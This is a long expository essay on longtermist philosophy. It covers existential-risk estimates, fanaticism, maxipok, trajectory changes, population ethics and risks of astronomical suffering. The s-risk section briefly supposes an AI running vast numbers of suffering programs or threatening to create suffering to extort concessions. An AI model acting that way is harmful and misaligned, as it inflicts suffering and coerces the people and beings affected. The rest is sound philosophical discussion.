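The last mistake is to assume that there will be as many people as there is room for. MacAskill pictures up to 5 × 10^16 future people on Earth. But average fertility has fallen from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and many countries are well below the level needed to keep their populations stable. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world average settled at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born.

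| Estimate | Published | Corrected | Orders of magnitude lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of biosecurity per year of life, with 20% total risk | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | 2.6 |
| The same, with an effect only this century | $18–50 | $35,000–100,000 | 3.3 |
| Bostrom's lives on Earth, with 20% risk | 10^16 | 4 × 10^9 | 6.4 |
| Lives in the Milky Way, with 20% risk | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10.4 |
| MacAskill's lives on Earth, with low fertility | 5 × 10^16 | 2–3 × 10^10 | about 6 |

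These losses overlap, so simply adding them together would be a mistake. For instance, if nearly everyone who will ever live is born in the next few centuries, later risks hardly matter.

The demographic correction is also the least certain over long periods, since it extends a trend of a few decades across many centuries. The trend could reverse if high-fertility groups came to make up most of the population, or if technology made raising children easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that washing machines and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline. But if he is right, a falling birth rate threatens nearly all of humanity's potential, and he accepts that raising it could matter at least as much as preventing extinction. He also notes that digital minds designed to value expansion might fill the available space even if humans never would.

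Thorstad also argues that if earlier calculations missed at least three factors this large, there are probably others that nobody has noticed, and these could raise or lower the estimate.

### Effects that fade

Forecasts tend to get less accurate the further ahead they reach. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether the size of the far future can make up for this. He compares spending $1 million on public health, which gives people 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with spending it on existential safety, which slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

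He estimates this effect very cautiously. He supposes that if everyone worked only on reducing the risk for a thousand years, they could raise the chance of survival by 1%. A million-dollar grant buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he estimates that it would raise the chance by two trillionths of 1%, or 2 × 10^-14.

The benefit then lasts until something cancels it. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the grant saved, or, if humanity had died out, another civilisation could have taken its place. In either case, what happened in the first thousand years no longer makes a difference. If such events happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance that the benefit survives for t years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the grant is

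p × ∫(v_e + v_s × n(st)) × e^(−rt) dt.

Here p is the change in the chance of survival, v_e is the yearly value of life on Earth, v_s is the yearly value of life around each settled star, and n(st) is the number of stars within reach after t years of travel at speed s. Tarsney assumes that settlement starts a thousand years from now and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, and that an average star supports 300 million people. The number of stars grows roughly with the cube of time, while the chance that the benefit persists shrinks exponentially. The exponential decline eventually outweighs the growth, so the result depends on how much value accumulates before then.

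| Yearly rate of cancelling events | With space settlement | On Earth only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 7,400 | 1 | 0.00009 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

Each value is a multiple of the value of a public health grant, so the safety grant is better wherever the figure is above 1. With space settlement, the safety grant is better if the rate is below about 1.3% a century. Without settlement, the rate must be below about one in 83 million a year, which Tarsney thinks is very demanding. But if $1 million lowered the risk by one in ten billion, and life in the solar system became a hundred times as valuable as it is now, the safety grant would be better even at a rate of 0.6% a year.

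Over much of the range, a tenfold fall in r makes the grant about ten thousand times as valuable, because the integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴. Even so, when r is one in 100,000 per year, 99% of the benefit arrives within about a million years. Tarsney therefore suggests that longtermists should perhaps plan for thousands or millions of years instead of billions.

Thorstad thinks settlers would spread more slowly than Tarsney assumes. If each new colony needed a thousand years to fill up before sending people another five light years, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.15% a century, roughly a ninth of Tarsney's figure.

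Tarsney's model doesn't assume the steep fall in risk that Thorstad doubts, but it allows for one. The chance of surviving the first thousand years is separate from r, the rate of risk after that, so the next few centuries can be far more dangerous than the rest of the future. Safety work has high value in the model when r is low.

Nobody knows what the rate will be, so Tarsney also calculates the safety grant's value using small probabilities of favourable conditions. He assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to large-scale settlement and, if that happens, one in 1,000 to a rate of no more than one in a million a year. These two assumptions alone make the grant worth about 47 public health grants. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that each star supports 10^25 simulated people instead of 300 million humans raises its value to about 160 billion public health grants. Nearly all of this value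 depends on a future in which all three conditions hold, which has a probability of 10^-12, and on the grant making the difference, which has a probability of 2 × 10^-14. The combined probability is about two in 10^26.

One reviewer of the paper thought that some of the favourable assumptions might deserve probabilities as low as 10^-1000. Tarsney calls this overconfident but admits that such judgements are partly subjective. The answer may therefore depend on whether someone chooses 10^-6 or 10^-1000, and nobody has practice in estimating probabilities this small.

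### Should tiny probabilities decide?

Bostrom presented the problem in a 2009 dialogue called "Pascal's Mugging". An unarmed man asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with an enormous number of happy days. If Pascal puts the chance of repayment at one in a quadrillion, the man only has to promise a thousand quadrillion days for the offer to be worth a thousand days on average. A big enough promise outweighs any doubt that doesn't grow with the promise, yet most people think Pascal should keep his wallet.

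**Fanaticism**, in this debate, is the view that any certain good, however great, is worse than any chance, however small, of a large enough prize. Maximising expected value implies fanaticism if there is no upper limit to how good an outcome can be, and fanaticism is harder to reject than it looks.

Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas show why with a series of trades. Suppose you are dying but have a ticket for one more good year of life. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You can then swap that for a hundred years at 99.9% of the previous probability, and so on. Each swap looks excellent because it offers ten times as many years at a slightly lower probability. But after 50,000 swaps, you have about two chances in 10^22 of an unimaginably long life, and otherwise you die at once.

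There are three ways to respond, and each is hard to accept. You can take every swap, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. You can refuse at some point, which they call timid, because you turn down a vastly greater prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C.

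The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. Some ways of rejecting it make choices depend on irrelevant facts. For example, if value has an upper limit, whether to take a gamble today can depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, because their lives may have already brought the total close to that limit. Wilkinson's argument makes fanaticism easier to accept, but it doesn't establish how likely any outcome is. A fanatic can still think that the more the mugger offers, the less likely he is to keep his promise.

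Tarsney suggests measuring how far a decision depends on extreme outcomes by removing the best and worst results of each option, up to some probability at each end, and seeing how much must be removed before a different option comes out ahead. On his cautious figures, ignoring outcomes with a probability of 10^-18 or less might be enough to make the public health grant the better choice. In earlier work he argued that people are sometimes free to ignore such small chances, but less so when they are very uncertain about how much value the world contains regardless of what they choose. By that standard, he thinks the choice between the two grants is a borderline case.

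Defenders of safety work often reply that the risks are not tiny. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe this century at one in six isn't relying on a mugger's promise. But a donor has to consider the chance of making a difference, which is much smaller. Tarsney mentions Benjamin Todd's estimate that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If every dollar lowers the risk equally, $1 million lowers it by one in ten million, which is five million times the reduction in Tarsney's cautious figure. One in ten million is roughly the chance of dying on a drive of a few miles in the United States, and people still think it's worth wearing a seat belt to reduce that risk.

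It would also be odd to ignore each small contribution when together they remove a large risk. If 100,000 donors could each give $1 million, and all refused because their own chance of mattering was too small, the percentage point of risk they could have removed together would remain. This answers the worry about small contributions but not the worry about a vast future, because the donors' chances of preventing a catastrophe add up, while the chance that humanity will ever settle the galaxy is the same for all of them, however many give.

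## Is avoiding catastrophe enough?

A donor who wants to help the far future can pay to make humanity's survival more likely, or to make the future better if humanity survives. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom proposes **maxipok**, a rule that favours survival. Under this rule, people should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which he defines as "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe". The rule applies when they act out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, not for their family or country.

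Read literally, maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike, so someone following it would choose a 99% chance of an acceptable future over a 98% chance of one twice as good. Bostrom doesn't recommend this. He calls maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb for setting priorities, because people clearly have moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. He argues that altruism is scarce, and that if safety work does many orders of magnitude more good than anything else, altruists shouldn't waste their efforts on projects that merely feel good.

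Bostrom also contrasts maxipok with maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Nobody can remove existential risk entirely. For example, vacuum decay that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago might destroy the Earth at any moment. The worst case is therefore imminent extinction whatever people do, so following maximin means choosing whatever would be best if extinction were imminent. Bostrom says this implies that everyone should start partying as if there were no tomorrow, which he finds tempting but implausible. Maxipok avoids this implication because it takes into account how likely the worst case is.

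### Small changes that last

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), Nick Beckstead objected that Bostrom had compared safety work with too few alternatives. Bostrom had given what Beckstead considered fairly plausible reasons to rank it above faster development and ordinary good works, such as curing a child's blindness. But some actions permanently change how the future unfolds without preventing a catastrophe, and Bostrom had no argument that safety work is better than these.

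Beckstead calls a lasting shift in humanity's course a trajectory change, and counts averting an existential catastrophe as an extreme example. Thomas Edison's light bulb mainly sped up development, because somebody else would have invented one later. The US Constitution did change the trajectory, because the framers could easily have written a different document, and theirs became hard to alter once the country had built its laws around it.

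Preventing extinction would matter more than improving social norms in a way that made the future a millionth better. But Beckstead argues that the bigger problem isn't always the better one to work on, since that also depends on how hard each problem is and how many people are already working on it. If humanity has an 80% chance of survival, making the future a millionth better is worth as much as raising that chance by 0.00008 percentage points. Someone who would find it easier to improve the future by that much than to raise the chance of survival by that much should work on improving the future.

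He therefore kept Bostrom's argument but widened its conclusion, so that what matters most is how our actions change the world's trajectory, by preventing a catastrophe or otherwise. He thought this favoured broad efforts, such as better education, science and political institutions, over plans against specific threats. He argued that plans shouldn't depend on predictions that people are bad at making. Nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life, for example. This is a good reason to distrust narrow plans but a weaker reason to trust broad ones, because if nobody can tell which way a change will push the far future, better schools might push it the wrong way.

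Bostrom replied in an email, which Beckstead published below his post. He wrote that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until nothing remains but "do what is best" and the philosopher has achieved "perfect sterility". He pointed out that existential catastrophe already includes many trajectory changes, such as getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state. He also said that maxipok is neutral between broad and narrow methods, so a supporter could favour improving schools to reduce existential risk.

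The most important part of Bostrom's reply was about how good different futures are likely to be. He thought the concept of existential risk is more useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into "very good ones and very bad ones". If they are spread evenly between the extremes, people need a more complicated calculation. He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division: extinction is all-or-nothing, and many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course. But he accepted that some factors, such as global values and coordination, might vary continuously, making the future better or worse by degrees.

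### A safer world that is also worse

MacAskill and Assadi centre their 2026 paper *Beyond Existential Risk* on a trade-off between reducing extinction risk and preserving the value of the future. They imagine a time when small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every future date.

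To analyse cases like this, they divide the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one. The subscript x means that people take the action, and b means that they take a baseline action that achieves nothing. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the action adds

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

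The first term is the action's **existential impact**, the value of changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its **trajectory impact**, the value of changing how good the future is without a catastrophe. If the future without a world government is worth 1, the government has these effects:

- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01.
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05.

The government therefore lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95, yet maxipok recommends it.

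The government would be worth having if the risk of extinction were above 5%, the point at which the two options are equally good. If the risk were 10%, for example, removing it would raise the expected value from 0.90 to 0.95.

The objection to maxipok also depends on authoritarian control making the future somewhat worse without ruining it. MacAskill and Assadi stipulate that it makes every future moment 5% worse. Suppose instead that the government had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth almost nothing, and otherwise did no harm. The average loss would be the same, but the tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so the government would raise existential risk from 1% to 5%, and maxipok would correctly reject it.

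MacAskill and Assadi restate maxipok as the testable claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, the claim might require an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible reduction in existential risk.

### Are futures either very good or nearly worthless?

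This version of maxipok would hold if, whatever people do, nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption **Dichotomy**. Suppose every future is worth either 0 to 1 points or 99 to 100. Improving a future within its group gains at most 1 point, while moving it from the bad group to the good one gains at least 98. Altruists could safely ignore everything except the chance of ending up in the good group. The world-government case could not arise, because no action could turn a future worth 100 into one worth 95.

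MacAskill and Assadi consider three ways to defend Dichotomy. One develops Bostrom's suggestion that good civilisations approach the best possible course. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might inevitably go on to achieve 90%, just as a planet captures any object that comes close enough.

The main objection is that powerful people may not want the best outcome. An immortal dictator could learn what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of changing their mind. Societies without a dictator could also misunderstand what is good, or put their own interests first.

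One economic reply is that people may get less and less satisfaction from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, but roughly the same satisfaction from each extra dollar they spend on doing good. Suppose someone gets 100 × ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x dollars on themselves and 0.001 units from each dollar spent on good causes. They will spend their first $100,000 on themselves and everything else on good causes. With a trillion dollars, they would spend only a ten-millionth of it on themselves. Even slightly altruistic people might therefore devote almost all of a galaxy's resources to doing good.

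MacAskill and Assadi answer that other desires can be just as hard to satisfy. Someone might want to live for as long as possible, or to own galaxies as collectibles. If many people each want to be the richest person in the world, their combined desire for wealth has no limit. Even people who try to act morally might build endless temples to their favourite god instead of doing what is actually good.

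A reader of the paper suggested that people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, would come to agree as they pooled their evidence. Pooling evidence wouldn't create agreement between people with more specific goals, such as one who wants to help chickens and another who wants to help cows. People could also agree and all be wrong, in which case their futures would be similar but not good.

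Another defence of Dichotomy assumes that the value of a future depends only on total wellbeing, and always rises with it but never passes an upper limit. If the limit is low enough, almost any decent future gets close to it.

The view that avoiding catastrophe is enough has some intuitive appeal. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, with little suffering and no environmental destruction. Few people would give up such a future for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

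However, the limit would have to fall within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving futures to reach, but high enough that the world isn't already close to it, or survival would add little value. Large alien populations would also be a problem, because anything humanity did would then change the total wellbeing in the universe only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough stretch. Making humanity's future ten times bigger would therefore make it nearly ten times better, just as on the total view.

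It is also much harder to believe in a limit on how bad the future could be. If having ten times as many suffering beings is ten times as bad, bad futures could differ enormously in value instead of all being close to zero.

The remaining defence is that the best uses of resources might be vastly better than the rest. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. For a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good in itself, it might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per unit of energy. If valorium is over a thousand times better than nearly anything else people are likely to make, a civilisation that makes something else will probably achieve only a tiny fraction of the value it could have.

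The evidence that some experiences are far more intense than others is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But in sight and hearing, each further increase in the strength of a stimulus tends to produce a smaller increase in sensation, and pleasure may work the same way.

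MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years that are neither good nor bad. They think the sure option is better, or at least that it is unclear which is better. This suggests that the best possible experiences are not clearly a thousand times better than the best ones people have now. But human experience may be a poor guide, since people did not evolve to be as happy as possible. They conclude that nobody should be confident either way.

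### Shared resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium is far better than everything else, several groups might divide the universe and use their shares differently. Suppose groups that make valorium hold 30% of the stars, and the others get a thousandth as much value per star. The future is worth just over 30% of the maximum. If humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, raising the valorium makers' share from 30% to 31% adds about 0.9% of the maximum in expectation. Cutting existential risk from 10% to 9% adds only about 0.3%. So a small shift in who controls resources could matter more than an equally small cut in existential risk, provided early claims to the stars last.

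The reader who suggested that moral views might converge argued that division could instead support Dichotomy. With very many groups, good and bad territories would average out, so nearly all surviving futures would have about the same value. This holds if the groups act independently. Suppose each has a 30% chance of making valorium. With ten equal groups, the share of resources that goes to valorium would typically be within about 14 percentage points of 30%, and with a million, within 0.05 points.

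But a predictable average can still change. If every group inherited the same laws or the same kind of AI, a change made before they separated could shift all of them at once. A change that raised each group's chance of making valorium from 30% to 31% would be just as valuable with a million groups as with ten. The reader also thought that the average would be hard to influence. If that is right, the case for concentrating on survival rests on that difficulty, however many groups there are.

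MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that nobody knows enough to be confident in Dichotomy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that all futures are worth 0 or 100, and a 50% chance that they are spread evenly between the two. Together, these give a 25% chance of a future worth between 25 and 75. An action that would improve the future by 5% if Dichotomy is false, and do nothing if it is true, still has half the expected value it would have if Dichotomy were certainly false.

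This conclusion doesn't follow if much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true. The best futures might then be so much better that Dichotomy should dominate the decision even if it is unlikely. Some methods of comparing value between moral theories give this result when Dichotomy is true because valorium is vastly better than everything else.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning leads to fanaticism. If a theory deserves extra weight because it implies that the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the rest, a theory that implies they are a hundred thousand times better deserves even more. There is always a more extreme theory, and it doesn't seem reasonable to consider each one a hundred times less probable than the last. The expected value of the best use of resources may then exceed any finite number. This is a strong objection to giving theories extra weight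 for their stakes, but it doesn't make Dichotomy any less likely.

### Surviving and flourishing

If good futures vary widely in value, we need to compare the scope for improving them with the scope for preventing catastrophe. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) estimate the expected value of the future as S × F. S, or **Surviving**, is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, which they take to be an almost total loss of value. F, or **Flourishing**, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of what is feasible.

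In his introduction to the *Better Futures* series, published by Forethought, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of survival and that a surviving future would be worth 10% of the best feasible one. He says this is close to his own view. Making survival certain would then add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%), while making the surviving future perfect would add 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. The first three rows of the table use his figures, and the others apply the same formula to more optimistic views of the future.

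| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.4 |

Making the future perfect would gain more than making survival certain whenever F is lower than S. But nobody can do either, so the ratios are little help in deciding where to spend the next dollar. Because the model multiplies S by F, increasing either one by a hundredth of its current level adds the same value. Raising S from 80% to 80.8% is worth as much as raising F from 10% to 10.1%. MacAskill prefers to compare equal numbers of percentage points, which at these levels makes a one-point rise in F eight times as valuable as a one-point rise in S. Which comparison is more useful depends on how hard each change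 is to achieve.

MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. He does think work on flourishing is more neglected, since most people already have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them. He also borrows Trammell's argument that worlds that need saving are more likely to be badly coordinated. If the expected value of such worlds were only 5% of the best feasible value, saving them all would gain 1% rather than 2%.

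The low figure for F needs its own defence, which Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill give in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a "near-best" future as one with at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half. They argue that even mostly-great futures are rare because the value of a future is like the product of many factors, so a very low score on any one of them removes most of the value. A civilisation that scores 90% on each of ten factors achieves only 35% of the possible value, and one that scores 80% on each achieves 11%. A civilisation that scores 100% on nine factors and 5% on the tenth achieves 5%.

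Population ethics could be one of these factors. An enormous population with modestly good lives could be excellent on the total view, but could make the world worse on a critical-level view, where a new life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above a threshold. *how hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the essay, adds that most such issues have no "safe" option that is sure to be great on most reasonable moral views.

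The common-sense utopia shows how much the estimate depends on moral theory. If it lasted a billion years, it would contain about 10^18 lives of a century each. On the total view, that is a hundred-trillionth of Bostrom's 10^32 biological lives across the accessible universe. Someone who thinks this utopia is nearly as good as possible would set F much higher and have more reason to focus on survival. The product model also assumes that a failure in one area spoils everything else. If justice and knowledge were each good on their own, a civilisation could do badly at one and still achieve much of the possible value.

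People might still reach a narrow target if enough of them aimed at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether they might agree on what is good, or whether a minority who understood it could bargain with everyone else. It compares the problem to a ship looking for an island, which may get there even if some of the crew don't want to. The essay's arguments significantly changed its authors' views. In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill had put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. At 1%, with an 80% chance of survival, the ratio in the table would be 396 instead of 36.

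### What the critics are rejecting

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt objects that a rule of thumb like maxipok can't be true or false. Cotton-Barratt argues that people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules, so one bad answer about a world government doesn't refute it. "Strong maxipok" is the claim that nearly everyone who wants to do the most good, impartially considered, should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle. That claim could be false, and Cotton-Barratt rejects it too, but says that even a supporter of maxipok might not have accepted MacAskill and Assadi's precise version.

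This is fair to Bostrom's caveat, though he also wrote that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" when people act out of impersonal concern for humanity. Cotton-Barratt's stronger point is that people need a better rule before they give up maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi propose to "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur", and suggest several ways to do it. But Cotton-Barratt points out that they don't directly argue that trying to follow this advice would do more good than following maxipok.

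Cotton-Barratt also suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that predictably make the long-term future worse might leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Such lock-ins would already count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok would cover most of what MacAskill and Assadi worry about. Cotton-Barratt accepts that there are exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

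*No Easy Eutopia* gives this reply some unintended support. If one bad factor is enough to ruin a future, many futures in which humanity survives are nearly worthless. Whether they count as existential catastrophes depends on the standard of comparison. A future worth 5% of the best feasible one looks like a flawed realization in Bostrom's scheme, because it falls so far short of what was possible. But on MacAskill's figures, the expected value of humanity's future is already only 80% × 10%, or 8%, of the best feasible value. A fall from 8% to 5% loses less than half of that expected value, too little to count as a catastrophe on Greaves's test. Someone who wants an "OK outcome" in the more demanding sense will often work on the same problems as MacAskill.

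Survival also has the practical advantage that people can support it while disagreeing about nearly everything else. As another forum commenter observed, the United States, China and Russia might all agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to choose them. Someone who tries to improve lock-in may therefore have to impose a choice on others.

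Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals avoid this problem because they only postpone the choice. Examples include a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and treaties on the rights of digital minds that lapse unless governments renew them. Rivals could sign these without agreeing on values, although whoever expects to win the race for space has less reason to sign. Other proposals, such as putting "morally-motivated" people in charge of designing permanent institutions, require somebody to decide who qualifies.

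In *Better Futures*, MacAskill aims for what he calls **viatopia**, a state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks it would probably have very low existential risk, many moral views, many options still open and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. Bostrom similarly suggested in his 2013 email to Beckstead that people might agree to work towards a civilisation that could be trusted to settle moral questions well where they have answers, and to find widely acceptable compromises where they don't.

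It is hard to know how to pursue either goal. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the 2026 paper, complained that maxipok assumes people know how to reduce existential risk. They can't even agree whether to slow AI down or to press on in the hope of making it safe before someone less careful builds it. Attempts to improve the future face the same uncertainty, and it may be worse there, because people trying to make the future 5% better may disagree about whether they have succeeded, while extinction is at least a recognizable failure.

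## Would losing the future be bad?

Calling extinction a failure assumes that the future it prevents would have been worth having. People may reject this assumption if they give great weight to suffering or to the harm humans do to animals, or if they doubt that creating happy people makes the world better. Greaves notes that even they would probably regard a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe.

*Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) compares worlds that share our past but differ in whether humanity dies out by some date. Because the past is shared, what matters is whether the rest of history would be good, even if history as a whole would not have been worth starting. Whether losing that future would be bad depends heavily on how we count people who might never exist. Mogensen condensed part of this work into a chapter called "Would a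 World Without Us Be Worse?".

### Counting possible people

The total view makes extinction enormously bad because it counts all the good lives that would never be lived. The same reasoning leads to what Parfit called the **repugnant conclusion**. A world of ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each has a total of one trillion. A world of two trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each has a total of two trillion, so it is better on this view, although every life in it is barely worth living. Parfit imagined such lives as containing nothing but "muzak and potatoes".

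Most people accept some trade of quality for quantity. *Population Ethics*, an introduction to the subject, notes that almost everyone would prefer our world to one containing a single, slightly happier person. The repugnant conclusion does count against the total view, but Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that any theory that avoids it has to give up some other principle.

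Mogensen thinks a similar choice may already arise between humans and wild animals. By one estimate, populations of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% in forty years. If wild animals have lives barely worth living, and many more of them would exist without us, the total view might favour the animals, though he doesn't try to work out whether it would. He also notes that our descendants may be the only ones able to protect life on Earth from the brightening Sun, about a billion years from now.

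A critical-level view avoids the repugnant conclusion by subtracting a fixed amount from the wellbeing of each life. If that amount is 10, a trillion future people with a wellbeing of 50 would add 40 trillion, so the stakes are still astronomical. But a trillion people with a wellbeing of 8 would subtract two trillion, so painless extinction would be better. Mogensen argues that if the threshold is high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, the lives of nearly all animals probably fall below it. The world would then be better without those animals, and humanity's destruction of wildlife would hardly count against humanity.

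If what matters is average wellbeing, a small population that lasts can be just as good as a vast one. But whether survival is good then depends on everyone else who ever lives, including past animals and any aliens. If most of them have terrible lives, adding people with slightly bad lives could raise the average, and survival would count as an improvement even if those future people would be better off never existing.

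### Happy lives and miserable ones

Many people think it would be wrong to create a child who would live in constant agony, but see no similar reason to create a happy one. The **procreation asymmetry** is the corresponding claim about value, that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, while adding a happy life makes it neither better nor worse. This seems to favour extinction, because any large future population will include some miserable people, and the happy ones apparently can't make up for them.

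Mogensen shows that this argument fails. Each number in the table is a person's lifetime wellbeing, and a dash means the person never exists.

| World | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – | – |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 1 | – |
| E | 5 | 5 | – |

World B adds two happy lives to World A, so the asymmetry implies that A isn't better than B. World C is plausibly better than B, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, so A isn't better than C, even though C contains a miserable life. A bad addition and a neutral one together therefore don't always make the world worse.

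The same reasoning creates a problem for anyone who accepts the asymmetry but wants to defend survival. E adds a happy life to A, so E isn't better than A. E is better than D, because the same two people have more wellbeing in total and share it equally. If D were better than A, E would be too. So D isn't better than A, even though Afryea is better off in D and the only other change is an extra happy life.

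The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because happy lives can cancel out other good things as well as bad ones. Someone who accepts the asymmetry therefore can't easily conclude that survival is better, even if it brings great art or scientific knowledge. In many cases, neither extinction nor survival is better. A larger future doesn't change this, since the extra happy lives add no value.

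David Benatar makes a related argument about individuals. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only for someone who exists. He concludes that being born is always a harm, and that it would be better if there were no more people. But he also accepts that a life with a little pleasure and no pain is no worse than never existing. A life with far more pleasure and a brief, mild pain seems better than that one, so it can't be worse than never existing either.

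### What if the future contains too much suffering?

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, defines **s-risks** as risks of events that cause cosmically significant amounts of suffering. "Significant" means large compared with the future suffering that people can expect and influence. An event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones would be an s-risk but not an existential risk, because almost none of the future's value would be lost.

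Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, some of which lead to wonderful futures and others to suffering on an unprecedented scale. Whether we should prevent extinction depends on the ratio of happiness to suffering in the expected future, and on how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. If the future would contain 20 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, someone who thinks 10 units are enough should want humanity to survive, while someone who thinks it takes 100 should not.

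They expect more happiness than suffering, perhaps much more, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering have equal weight. But they reject the ratio of a million to one that some people in effective altruism had suggested to them. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that is a by-product of large projects, suffering that powerful agents cause on purpose, and suffering that occurs without anyone's involvement. For example, an AI might run enormous numbers of useful programs that happen to feel pain, or threaten to create suffering to extort concessions.

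*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik 2011) estimates a 70% chance that human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevented. This estimate doesn't count happiness or anything else of value. The conclusion might change if aliens would otherwise settle the same region and cause more suffering. Suppose settlement under humane values would cause half as much suffering as settlement by aliens or a runaway AI. If humane values have a 50% chance of staying in control, the expected suffering is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 of the alien level. Human settlement then reduces suffering only if the chance of aliens coming instead is above 75%. Tomasik thinks a chance that high is hard to defend, and MacAskill estimates the chance at about 50%.

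Under negative utilitarianism, the strictest suffering-focused view, a world's value depends only on how much suffering it contains. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that this view would favour using a weapon that killed everyone painlessly. Mogensen points out that killing only humans would leave the suffering of other animals, so the argument needs a weapon that kills them too. Center for Reducing Suffering's *comments on the weight of suffering* adds that people can combine a strong priority for suffering with other values that count against extinction. It also questions whether extinction is always bad, using a thought experiment in which nobody wants children, society looks after everyone in old age, and humanity ends without violence or frustrated wishes. This scenario removes much of what people usually fear about extinction.

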